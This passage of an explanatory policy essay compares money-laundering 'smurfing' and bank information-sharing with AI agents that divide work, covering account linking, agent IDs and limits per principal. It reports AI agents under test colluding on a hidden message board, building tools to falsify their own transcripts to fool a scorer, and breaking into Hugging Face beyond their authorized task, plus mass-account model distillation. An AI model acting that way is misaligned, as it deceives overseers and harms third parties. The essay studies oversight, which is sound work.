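A bank usually has to be suspicious before it asks other banks for information. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Terrorist/Anti-Money Laundering Information-Sharing by Financial Institutions under FINCEN's Regulations* describes 314(b) as a way for institutions to confirm or dispel suspicions by asking others for input. That helps Bank A, which had a complaint from a victim, but it doesn't help catch a smurf whose $7,500 deposits looked ordinary at all five banks. Clearer guidance won't remove this limit, because it comes from the scheme's design.

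The second obstacle is that the bank that sends a warning often gets none of the benefit. Suppose a warning costs Bank A $100 in staff time and saves four other banks $60 each, or $240 in total. If all five banks sent one such warning, each would spend $100, save $240 and end up $140 better off. But a bank that sent none while the other four did would be $240 better off, so each bank has a reason to leave the warnings to the others.

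This affects enquiries less than it affects warnings, because the bank that asks wants the answer for its own case, and the bank that answers may need information in return next month. Two large banks that deal with each other every week can keep this exchange going. A small bank that asks twice a year has less to offer and may wait longer for a reply. The most helpful part of the 2026 fact sheet could be the freedom to warn banks with no known connection to the suspect, but the sender gains least from those warnings.

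Giving banks a larger share of fraud losses would somewhat change their incentives to share information. The British reimbursement rule gives both the victim's bank and the mule's bank a reason to stop a payment, but a similar rule would not directly reward Bank A for warning a third bank about a mule who might apply for an account there next week.

Banks also fear being sued. McDermott reports that institutions have historically hesitated to share information about fraud because they were unsure about the scope of section 314(b) and about confidentiality. Stipano adds that a customer can always sue, even if the bank eventually wins. Because sharing under section 314(b) is voluntary, a bank can avoid that risk by not sharing, without breaking any rule.

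But doubt about whether the protection covers fraud can't be the whole explanation, because it has always covered suspected laundering, and at most 3.3% of SARs about laundering mention it. Cost and the lack of any reward seem more likely to explain the rest, although nobody appears to have measured how much each one matters. A cheap way to start would be to survey banks that registered but never sent an enquiry.

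Some of the delay occurs inside the banks. Sidley suggests that banks check whether their fraud staff know when to pass a case to the anti-laundering staff and do so fast enough. If money leaves American mule accounts as quickly as it leaves British ones, an enquiry held up for a manager's approval may help to identify the mule but won't recover much.

Pressure from supervisors might change this. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) pointed banks to the fact sheet on 9 July 2026. Sidley thinks the FDIC's letter may lead to more questions from examiners. McDermott is less sure, and the Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026) still describes participation as voluntary.

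### Who is outside the scheme?

Section 314(a) of the same Act gives a rough idea of how many institutions are missing from section 314(b) sharing. It lets police and other agencies, through FinCEN, require institutions to search their records for named suspects. In fiscal year 2025 it covered 13,887 institutions, nearly twice as many as had registered under section 314(b). They searched for 6,883 suspects and reported 64,259 matches, or about nine for each suspect. This suggests that serious suspects often have records at several institutions, and that institutions will find those records when they are required to look. The average customer would produce far fewer matches, because investigators already had good reason to suspect the people they named.

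If about 52% of institutions have registered and a controller picks two at random, there is about a 27% chance that both can use section 314(b) with each other. The real chance is probably much higher, because large banks hold most of the accounts and are more likely to register. A controller also can't easily target unregistered banks, since FinCEN shows the list only to participants. But he can disrupt sharing without knowing which banks have registered. If one bank in a chain of four hasn't, the banks on either side of it can't ask it questions under the protection of section 314(b), and they may not know whom to ask next.

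Depository institutions such as banks and credit unions account for 4,500 of the 7,200 registrations. Money services businesses account for only 380, even though they filed 1.26 million SARs in 2025, about a quarter of the total. A bank tracing money through a small remittance shop may therefore find that the shop hasn't registered. But the 380 may include the largest firms, so the scheme could still reach most customers of money services businesses.

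Other businesses can't join. A social media company may hold the advertisement that recruited the student and the messages that told her where to send the money. A telephone company may know who pays for the phone that logged in to both accounts. Neither is a financial institution under the rule, so section 314(b) doesn't protect a bank that gives them information.

The driver's $90,000 went abroad, where section 314(b) mostly does not apply. It covers a foreign bank only if American law requires that bank to run an anti-laundering programme. Bank B may tell other foreign banks the facts about the payment, and FinCEN encouraged this in its 2025 guidance, but section 314(b)'s legal protection does not cover that sharing. Bank B must also consider privacy law in both countries. If the facts came from Bank A under section 314(b), Bank B may pass them on only for the purposes the rule permits.

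### Singapore, Britain and the European Union

Other countries have made different choices about who may share and when.

| | Who may share | When | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, section 314(b) | Registered institutions with anti-laundering programmes | They suspect laundering or terrorism, which FinCEN takes to include fraud | No |
| Singapore, COSMIC | Six large banks at launch | A customer shows enough warning signs in one of three areas of risk | Not at launch, but planned for some cases |
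| United Kingdom, 2023 Act | Mainly businesses under anti-laundering regulation | Another firm asks, or the firm has acted against a customer | No |
| European Union, Article 75 | Members of an approved type of partnership | The customer carries higher risk, or they need more information to judge | No |

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), opened a secure platform called COSMIC in April 2024. MAS runs the platform, so it can see what banks share. A bank can ask another for information, share it without being asked, or issue an alert about a customer who has crossed a higher threshold. COSMIC first covered the misuse of companies and trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. The student would fall outside these categories, but a shell company that received money from twenty students might be covered.

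A bank in Singapore must also let a customer respond to its concerns before it ends the relationship because of information from COSMIC. Section 314(b) has no such requirement. Under Singapore's rule, the driver in the example could at least produce a receipt for the machinery, if the machinery existed.

Since January 2024, Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has protected firms from claims that they breached a customer's confidentiality by sharing information about economic crime. The Act explicitly covers fraud, whereas FinCEN infers that section 314(b) covers fraud because it covers laundering. A firm can share when another firm asks for help, or when it has decided to restrict or refuse a customer because of its concerns. Some firms, including banks, can also share through a third party, such as a company that runs a database. The Act doesn't set aside data protection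 law, so a bank can still break that law by sharing more than it needs to.

Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 also sometimes permits firms to share information that reveals the existence of a SAR, according to Clyde & Co. An American bank can share such information with another bank only when they are working on a joint report.

Article 75 of the EU's anti-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, will let banks and other regulated businesses form partnerships to share information once supervisors have checked the arrangements. Public authorities may also join. The article limits which customers members may discuss, and those limits helped end Transaction Monitoring Netherlands. Members must also make their own assessment of the information they receive before acting against a customer, which should make it harder for one bank's mistake to get someone's accounts closed everywhere.

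There isn't enough published evidence to rank the four. Article 75 has no results yet, and neither Singapore nor Britain appears to publish regular counts comparable with FinCEN's. Even FinCEN doesn't report how many mule accounts banks closed or how much money they recovered because of information from another bank.

Singapore's plan to make some sharing compulsory is the only one of these measures aimed directly at banks that prefer to let others do the work. It would probably produce more warnings, but many might be poor. If banks can be penalized for failing to warn but not for warning mistakenly, they have good reason to send a warning whenever they are in doubt. The banks that receive it then have to work out whether the customer has done anything wrong.

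## Have AI agents or AI accounts already divided work in this way?

AI agents have already worked together in large numbers without permission, and companies have allegedly used thousands of accounts to copy a rival's AI model. Neither case is quite smurfing, because the agents don't seem to have divided their work to keep each part small, and in the alleged copying, people divided the work.

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can run programs or search the web as well as write text. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and context (the instructions, files and earlier steps it works from). Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

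One principal can have many instances, because a user can start several or let one agent start others. OpenAI trains its leading models to launch a small number of "subagents" and share a task among them, according to its technical report on the incident described below. Suppose a firm asks an agent to check 300 invoices, and the agent gives 100 to each of three subagents. There are four instances, but only one principal and one account with the AI company. If the firm opened four accounts under different names instead, the AI company would see four customers.

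Dividing work like this is normally harmless. Smurfing has four features that together make it hard to detect: many actors, a common controller, a division that keeps each part from attracting attention, and separate institutions that each see only some of the parts. The table compares two cases from 2026 with the $900,000 example.

| | Many actors | Common controller | Parts kept below notice | Separate institutions |
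|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 in cash | 12 people | Yes | Yes, $7,500 per deposit | 5 banks |
| Hugging Face incident | About 1,200 agent instances | No person, but some agents assigned work to others | No | Yes, but apparently not to hide anything |
| Copying of Claude | About 24,000 accounts | Allegedly one company behind each of three campaigns | Partly | Partly |

### The Hugging Face incident

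In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. This section says that an agent believed something when the agent wrote so in its reasoning.

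The test, called ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Some tasks were impossible to complete as intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

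Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and on 8 July one of them left a note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

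The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

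OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. There is some evidence for each account. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. The model classified 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The researchers didn't check these classifications in detail and found the two motives hard to separate.

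### Who was in charge?

No person directed the attack. OpenAI was the principal of every agent, because it had started them all and set their tasks, but the attack went beyond those tasks. OpenAI therefore needed to notice that the agents were working together, rather than establish that they had the same principal.

Some agents assigned work to others. One of them organised several large projects and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues chose at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. But different agents led the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers classified 100 agents' reasons for joining it, and only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have joined because the attack looked useful. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took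 part, although at least one refused because it considered the activity malicious.

The main coordinators had all stopped running by early on 12 July, and the attack then faded. Many other agents stopped at about the same time, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish, so the timing doesn't show how much the attack depended on its coordinators.

OpenAI thinks the agents cooperated because they had generalised from their training, which often rewarded working with other agents through an official tool. In May, OpenAI had seen agents leave notes for one another in the same package store. Wijk and colleagues note that similar message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the behaviour isn't unique to this test.

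The agents divided their work for different reasons than smurfs, who split cash to stay under a limit. Hundreds of agents could try more ideas than one could, and some experiments needed an agent that was willing to fail its own test. Several agents took that risk to get information for the others. Agents also worked together on tools for falsifying their own transcripts, which Wijk and colleagues doubt a single agent could have built. They aimed to fool the scorer they expected, not to make each agent's share of the work look small. The only successful falsifications the researchers found were small tests. The agents also weren't especially discreet as a group. Days earlier, agents had sent so much traffic through the package store that it stopped working.

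### What could one transcript show?

One agent's transcript often revealed much more than a single $7,500 deposit does, because many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems. Anyone reading that transcript could have seen that the agent was exceeding its instructions, without knowing about any other agent.

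After the incident, OpenAI ran some of the transcripts through an automatic review system that it offers to customers but that wasn't running during the test. It reports that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. This is the company's own preliminary result, and OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless actions the system would also have flagged.

A single transcript couldn't show the size of the attack. It might show an agent finding the message board and offering to help, but not that hundreds of others had done the same, or which agent had first proposed the work. The messages alone weren't enough either, because they were strings of abbreviations. The researchers at first mistook an agent's name for a stage in one of the projects.

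On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts and weren't sure that each name on the board belonged to a single agent. OpenAI then gave them an overlapping set of 1,196, and they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. They needed the messages and nearly all the transcripts to do this, much as an investigator needs records from most of the banks in a smurfing scheme.

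OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published report. The researchers state that the report mentions any other removal that was important to their conclusions. A more serious limit is that they had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The figure of about 1,200 agents is probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, because a simple text search was enough to find transcripts that mentioned the board.

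### OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs before the attack. On 27 June, an alert led them to agents that were using the package store as a message board in an earlier run of ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the store failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The incident responders still didn't understand how significant the message board was.

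Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have led it to respond earlier. It would not have needed any other company's records to stop the agents at this stage.

After the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held evidence that the other lacked. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible.

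On 19 July another alert, about different activity, led OpenAI to investigate its test systems. It found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account at a third company, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found that account and the address of OpenAI's package store.

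These matches revealed a connection, as did the phone that linked the student's account to the driver's. By then, the attack had been over for a week. The agents had used several companies' services to get internet access, storage and information. Neither report suggests that they did so to stop any one company from seeing everything, but using several companies still made the attack harder to trace.

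### Thousands of accounts that asked one model for answers

The second case looks more like smurfing, although it involved accounts rather than agents. Anthropic sells access to an AI model called Claude. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines distillation as training one model on another's outputs so that it learns to do what the other can do. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objected because it hadn't given permission and doesn't sell Claude in China.

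*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) alleges that about 24,000 accounts were used for more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and the model's answer.

| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
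| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Data attached to the requests and technical infrastructure; the timing fitted its published product plans |

The exchanges were evidently not spread evenly across the accounts. If they had been, each account would have made about 670, which a busy programmer could easily do. But Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

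A single request could look ordinary. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as many businesses might. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such requests tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic believes that DeepSeek spread its requests partly to avoid detection, but also to get more answers and to keep going if some accounts failed. A smurf would have no reason to split his cash if nobody reported large deposits, but a company that wants 13 million answers might use many accounts even if nobody were watching. It would also need to give false details just to get access from China.

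According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced them as Anthropic banned them. It played much the same role as the Chinese laundering networks that run mules for Mexican cartels, because it managed accounts for customers who used what passed through them.

Resellers make it harder to link accounts in one respect. This network mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, so two accounts with the same payment card might share a reseller but serve different people. Anthropic needed further evidence, such as the data that pointed to particular researchers, to trace requests from the reseller to the company. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. This suggests that the accounts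 were directed together, but many ordinary customers also switch quickly when a better model appears.

Most of the problem was within one company, Anthropic. Like a bank with thousands of smurfs among its own customers, it could compare their accounts without anyone's permission. But some requests came through other firms' cloud platforms, and in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own services.

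Outsiders can't check the accusation properly, because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. Anthropic competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for American export limits on advanced chips. It says it has high confidence in the accusation and describes several kinds of evidence that agree. None of the three companies had responded publicly or answered journalists when TechInformed covered the story.

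Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating corporate law. In its own post, Anthropic made the narrower claim that they had violated its terms of service and regional restrictions.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many innocent customers its detection systems flagged. A shop that asks Claude to describe each of its 50,000 products will send highly repetitive requests, and a large employer may pay for many accounts with one card. Such customers can look like coordinated abusers, just as payrolls and marketplaces look like mule networks in a transaction graph.

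People have also divided harmful work into requests that each look innocent, as Anthropic described in its November 2025 report on an espionage campaign. This doesn't require many accounts, so it can be closer to structuring than to smurfing.

### What do AI developers tell one another?

When it made its accusation, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. An indicator could be an internet address that a fraudulent account had used, which another company could look for in its own records.

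Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. They founded the Forum, a non-profit, with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with the arrangement.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguished authorised from adversarial distillation in a definition it published on the same day as Anthropic's accusation. Companies need a distinction like this before they can warn one another, because it is normal for a developer to distil its own model.

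It is harder to tell how well the sharing works. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it has found because of another company's information, or whether a customer it wrongly reports to others can find out and object. FinCEN's counts of reports that mention section 314(b) are a crude measure of sharing between banks, but AI developers don't appear to publish any measure of their own sharing.

The reported arrangement also concerns outsiders who copy models, and each of the three companies stands to gain from stopping them. A developer whose own agents have misbehaved has less reason to warn others, because doing so reveals its own failure. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face soon after finding the credentials, reported the weaknesses in the package store to the company that makes the software, and later published its own account. Wijk and colleagues worried that a report like theirs could discourage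 other developers from inviting investigators in, and they acknowledge that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

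## What does the comparison predict for AI agents, and where does it fail?

If AI agents resemble smurfs, a limit on each agent will do little to constrain the person who runs them all. The financial record supports this prediction and three others. Nobody appears to have tested any of them in a controlled trial, but the cases from 2026 provide some evidence.

### A ticket tout with 1,200 agents

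Suppose a tout uses AI agents to buy concert tickets for resale. Three AI companies, A, B and C, each let one agent instance spend up to $50 a day. The tout runs 400 instances at each company, so the most he can spend in a day is

400 × 3 × $50 = $60,000.

This is the earlier formula for cash deposits, with instances in place of people and AI companies in place of banks.

The companies could lower the limit per instance, or they could limit the principal's total, which requires adding up the spending of every instance that acts for him.

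| Limit | Most he can spend with 1,200 instances | How he could get back to $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per instance | $60,000 | No change needed |
| $25 per instance | $30,000 | Start 400 more instances at each company |
| $50 per instance, and $1,000 in total at A | $41,000 | Move 380 instances from A to B and C |
| $50 per instance, and $1,000 in total at each company | $3,000 | Use 20 names at each company |
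| $50 per instance, and $1,000 in total across all three | $1,000 | Use 60 names |

If only company A limits his total spending, he can spend $1,000 there instead of $20,000, but he can still spend $40,000 at B and C. He can also move the instances he no longer needs at A to B and C. If all three companies set separate limits on his total, more instances won't help him, but he can get around the limits by using the same 20 names at each company. If the companies share one limit, he needs 60 names to spend the same amount, and names are harder to get than instances.

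The ticket seller may be better placed than any of the AI companies to detect the scheme. If all 1,200 instances buy from one seller, that seller has a record of every purchase and only has to notice that the buyers are connected, perhaps by a delivery address. If the tout spreads his purchases over 30 sellers, each receives only about $2,000.

### Limits on each instance won't limit the principal

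A limit on each instance of an AI agent does not limit the total if nothing limits the number of instances. It is less certain that people will start more instances to get around a limit.

People already use multiple accounts in a similar way. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites someone who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating synthetic music and creating fake accounts to play it. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's accusation are weaker evidence, because the company doesn't say what limits a single account would have reached.

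The prediction would be wrong if AI companies limited each instance and the heaviest users' totals fell and stayed down. That could happen if instances were expensive enough to run.

### People will divide work where monitors stop adding

Douglas Denemark bought cheques at about 14 institutions, none of which had to count what he bought at the others. The comparison predicts that someone who divides a task among AI agents to hide it will put the parts where no single monitor will combine them. That person would use several accounts at one AI company if it checks each account separately, or several companies if it is good at linking accounts.

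Anthropic reports that Moonshot's mix of account types made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. This fits the prediction, but spreading requests across accounts also helps a customer keep access when Anthropic bans some of them.

A new American rule on data centres that rent advanced AI chips to companies based in China and other restricted countries could provide a better test. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a data centre if they know it will give such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 15,800 units each. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says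 the total covers a single data centre or several linked ones.

A Chinese company could apparently rent 10 million units from each of three unconnected data centres, 30 million in all, without passing the threshold at any of them. Dividing separate jobs among the three would be easier than dividing one training run, which might put the company over the threshold because the rule treats sites that share resources or balance workloads as linked.

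If the prediction is right, investigators will find restricted companies renting just under 12 million units from several unconnected data centres. It would count against the prediction if rentals didn't cluster below the threshold, or if companies mostly evaded the rule by renting everything from one place under a false name.

### Linking will matter more than tighter limits

The tout can get around a tighter limit by starting more instances, but if the companies link his instances, he has to find more names. The prediction is based on this, and it assumes that the companies link nearly all of his instances correctly.

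Anthropic traced the copying campaigns by linking accounts. A stricter check on each request would probably have missed many of them, because the requests looked ordinary. But the company hasn't compared linking accounts with tighter limits, and it can only describe the campaigns it found.

In Project Hertha, simulated banks found only 12% more illicit accounts when they received risk scores from the payment system. This is a much smaller gain than calculations that assume perfect linking would suggest.

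An AI company could test the prediction by tightening limits for one random group of customers and linking accounts more thoroughly for another. If abuse fell further in the group with tighter limits, the prediction would be wrong. The company would have to watch for abusers who moved from one group to the other.

### AI companies will share little without protection and a reward

American banks have had legal protection since 2001 for sharing information with each other about suspected money laundering, yet only about 1.4% of suspicious activity reports mention such sharing. AI companies have no equivalent protection and often gain nothing by warning a competitor, so they will probably share even less.

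Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, deters AI companies from cooperating on safety. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and he suggests that legal caution may have been the reason.

However, under a voluntary agreement, companies in the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged information about ways to get past models' safeguards, possible attackers and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

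AI companies already share some information, so the comparison can predict only that they will be selective. They will warn one another about outsiders who threaten them all, such as those who copy their models, but seldom about their own agents' misconduct or a customer they have just banned. The Forum's update gives no counts that would test this prediction. It would be wrong if members published figures showing that they often warned one another about their own agents or newly banned customers.

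### Agents' actions don't add up like dollars

A bank can add one $7,500 deposit to another because every dollar counts the same. An AI company can add up spending, computing power or the number of emails sent in the same way, but not information. Suppose one customer's three agents separately look up a jeweller's opening hours, the model of its safe and the dates of the owner's holiday. Together the answers would help a burglar, although no total has passed a limit. Another customer's agents might make 10,000 requests about jewellers for a trade directory and harm nobody. To tell the two customers apart, a monitor has to judge what someone could do with all the answers, which is much harder than counting them.

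Money leaves an account when the owner sends it on, but an agent that passes on a password still has it, and a hundred other agents can use it too. A bank that freezes nine mule accounts in ten stops roughly nine tenths of the money from reaching the controller. In the Hugging Face incident, stopping nine agents in ten might not have stopped the attack, because one agent's discovery could help all the others.

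### Instances are easy to replace, and they behave alike

If each of the tout's instances costs $2 a day to run, that is 4% of the $50 it spends, close to the 5% the student kept from the payment she forwarded. An instance isn't always cheaper than a mule, but the tout can start hundreds more in minutes, and he doesn't have to persuade them or worry that they will steal from him.

A mule may also talk to the police. Similarly, an instance may refuse a task, as at least one did in the Hugging Face incident, and developers could train agents to report suspicious instructions. But each mule decides for herself, so a controller who recruits more of them runs a greater risk that one will inform. A hundred copies of the same model with the same instructions will probably decide much the same way, so if one doesn't report the tout, the others probably won't either. If the model does refuse, the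 tout may lose all his instances at that company at once.

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on the same internal OpenAI model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. This similarity could help agents coordinate without a controller, because two copies looking for a place to leave a message may well choose the same one. It could also help staff who monitor the agents, because once they know how one agent carried out an attack, they can search other agents' records for the same steps.

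Similar behaviour is poor evidence that agents share a principal, though, because unrelated customers use copies of the same model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that a model hash, a code that identifies a particular release of a model, can group agents that run the same release but can't distinguish one instance from another.

### An AI company can know more than a bank

A bank knows that the student sent $38,000 abroad, but it hasn't read the message telling her to. An AI company can record both the instructions an agent receives and everything it does. It should therefore be better than a bank at finding schemes that stay within its own service, provided it keeps the records and checks them in time. OpenAI had the records of the Hugging Face attack while it was happening but didn't know that its agents were responsible.

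This advantage disappears when the tout uses other companies. Company A can't see what his instances do at B and C, just as a bank can't see deposits at its competitors. If he runs a freely available model on his own computers, no AI company has any record of it.

### Harmless work has the same shape

If an agent gives parts of a task to subagents and combines their results, the messages form a scatter-gather pattern. Suppose agents do a million jobs a day, of which 100 are harmful, and that all the harmful jobs and 40% of the harmless ones have this pattern. Selecting only the jobs with the pattern raises the harmful share from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,000, which is still far too low to justify an investigation.

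A divided task is more suspicious when its parts belong to accounts presented as unrelated. A firm that checks invoices has no obvious reason to give its three subagents accounts in different names. Even then, there are innocent explanations, such as three employees who signed up separately.

### There may be no controller to find

Linking the agents that attacked Hugging Face to OpenAI would have shown whom to call, but not who had planned the attack.

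Many honest users can also cause harm together. Suppose 10,000 people each ask an agent to find an earlier hospital appointment, and the agents check the booking system so often that the system fails. Each person has only one agent and has broken no limit, and investigators would find no secret connection between them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Smurfing resembles only collusion, while the hospital example is closer to miscoordination. The paper's seven risk factors include "emergent agency", in which a group of agents develops goals or abilities that its members don't have individually. Methods for finding a hidden controller would often miss both miscoordination and emergent agency. The hospital would do better to limit all automated requests to its booking system, whoever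 sends them.

### Giving each agent an ID

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each agent instance. The ID would contain a unique identifier and other information, such as past incidents and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

In one of their examples, a user starts an agent to carry out telephone scams. The agent creates subagents, possibly at several AI companies, and tells them to make the calls. Each subagent gives its ID to the telephone company, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the subagents to the original agent and find the user.

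Existing tools make this harder. Chan and colleagues (2025) explain that the access token an agent uses at one service can't link that agent to its activity elsewhere, or link a subagent to the agent that created it. But the police could also trace the callers through their internet addresses, so the 2024 paper claims only that IDs might save time in this case.

An agent's ID can be traced to a person only if someone has checked who the user is and linked that identity to the agent. The 2025 paper calls this identity binding. A trusted intermediary could keep the user's name private and reveal it when there was a legal reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

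The tout could avoid the links without forging an ID by copying one agent's output by hand into a new session, which would have no recorded link to the first. He could also write a program that combines the work of instances at A and B. AI companies could search a user's sessions for similar inputs, but the 2024 paper suggests that such invasive measures may suit only high-stakes uses.

He could also borrow somebody else's ID. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend IDs because a borrower could damage their reputation. The record of money mules suggests that many people would do it for a small fee, and that some wouldn't understand what they had agreed to. If IDs worked well, the tout could still divide the work, but he might have to recruit 60 people, pay them and trust them not to talk, as a money launderer does. This is an inference from banking, since no large ID system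 for agents exists yet.

The 2024 paper recommends limited experiments and would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. But if each unidentified agent had its own limit, the tout could stop using IDs and start more agents. If they all shared one limit, he could use up everybody else's allowance.

### Do agent IDs work?

The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is too early to judge whether such systems will work at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

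*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tests a way to trace an agent to its owner without requiring every agent to register in advance. An investigator puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, into material the agent will read, and the AI company then searches its records for the canary. In tests on real agents, canaries made of particular words worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. Canaries that relied on meaning survived paraphrasing, and filtering them out made the agent worse at its task.

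This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most proposals, but it concerns tracing one agent rather than adding up the work of many. The method also works only with the AI company's help, and if the tout had registered under a false name, it would lead only to that name. To discover that he used all three companies, an investigator would have to trace at least one of his agents at each.

IDs can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. If someone steals a customer's ID and uses it to send spam, the customer may lack the money or expertise to prove he wasn't responsible. Ms A had a similar problem when Monzo treated her as a mule. Services could also record the IDs they deal with and learn a lot about each user, much as websites do with cookies. With less anonymity, fewer people may be willing to report wrongdoing by their employers.

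People may also trust an ID too much. The 2025 paper cites research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. The websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, apparently because less trustworthy sites were more likely to seek certification.

### Setting a total for each principal

A limit on the principal's total spending works against the tout because the agents' purchases add up. It would not stop the burglar whose agents made three requests, and it could hurt large customers with ordinary needs. Suppose a supermarket chain has 500 branches, and an agent at each buys $40 of supplies a day. The chain needs $20,000 a day, so a $1,000 daily limit would leave each branch with $2.

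AI companies could set higher limits for customers whose business they have checked. This would favour established firms over new ones and give the tout a reason to buy or imitate an established firm.

The companies would also make mistakes when linking accounts. Suppose one has a million customers and wrongly links 0.5% of them to someone else, perhaps because they share a payment card or an address. Then 5,000 people would share a limit with someone who has nothing to do with their work. Most could explain the mistake and carry on if the company only delayed their purchases, but banning every linked account when one misbehaved would punish innocent people.

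### Checking who rents the computers

People who run their own agents may still rent the computers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. The scheme would apply only above a threshold, to avoid burdening customers who aren't developing the most advanced models.

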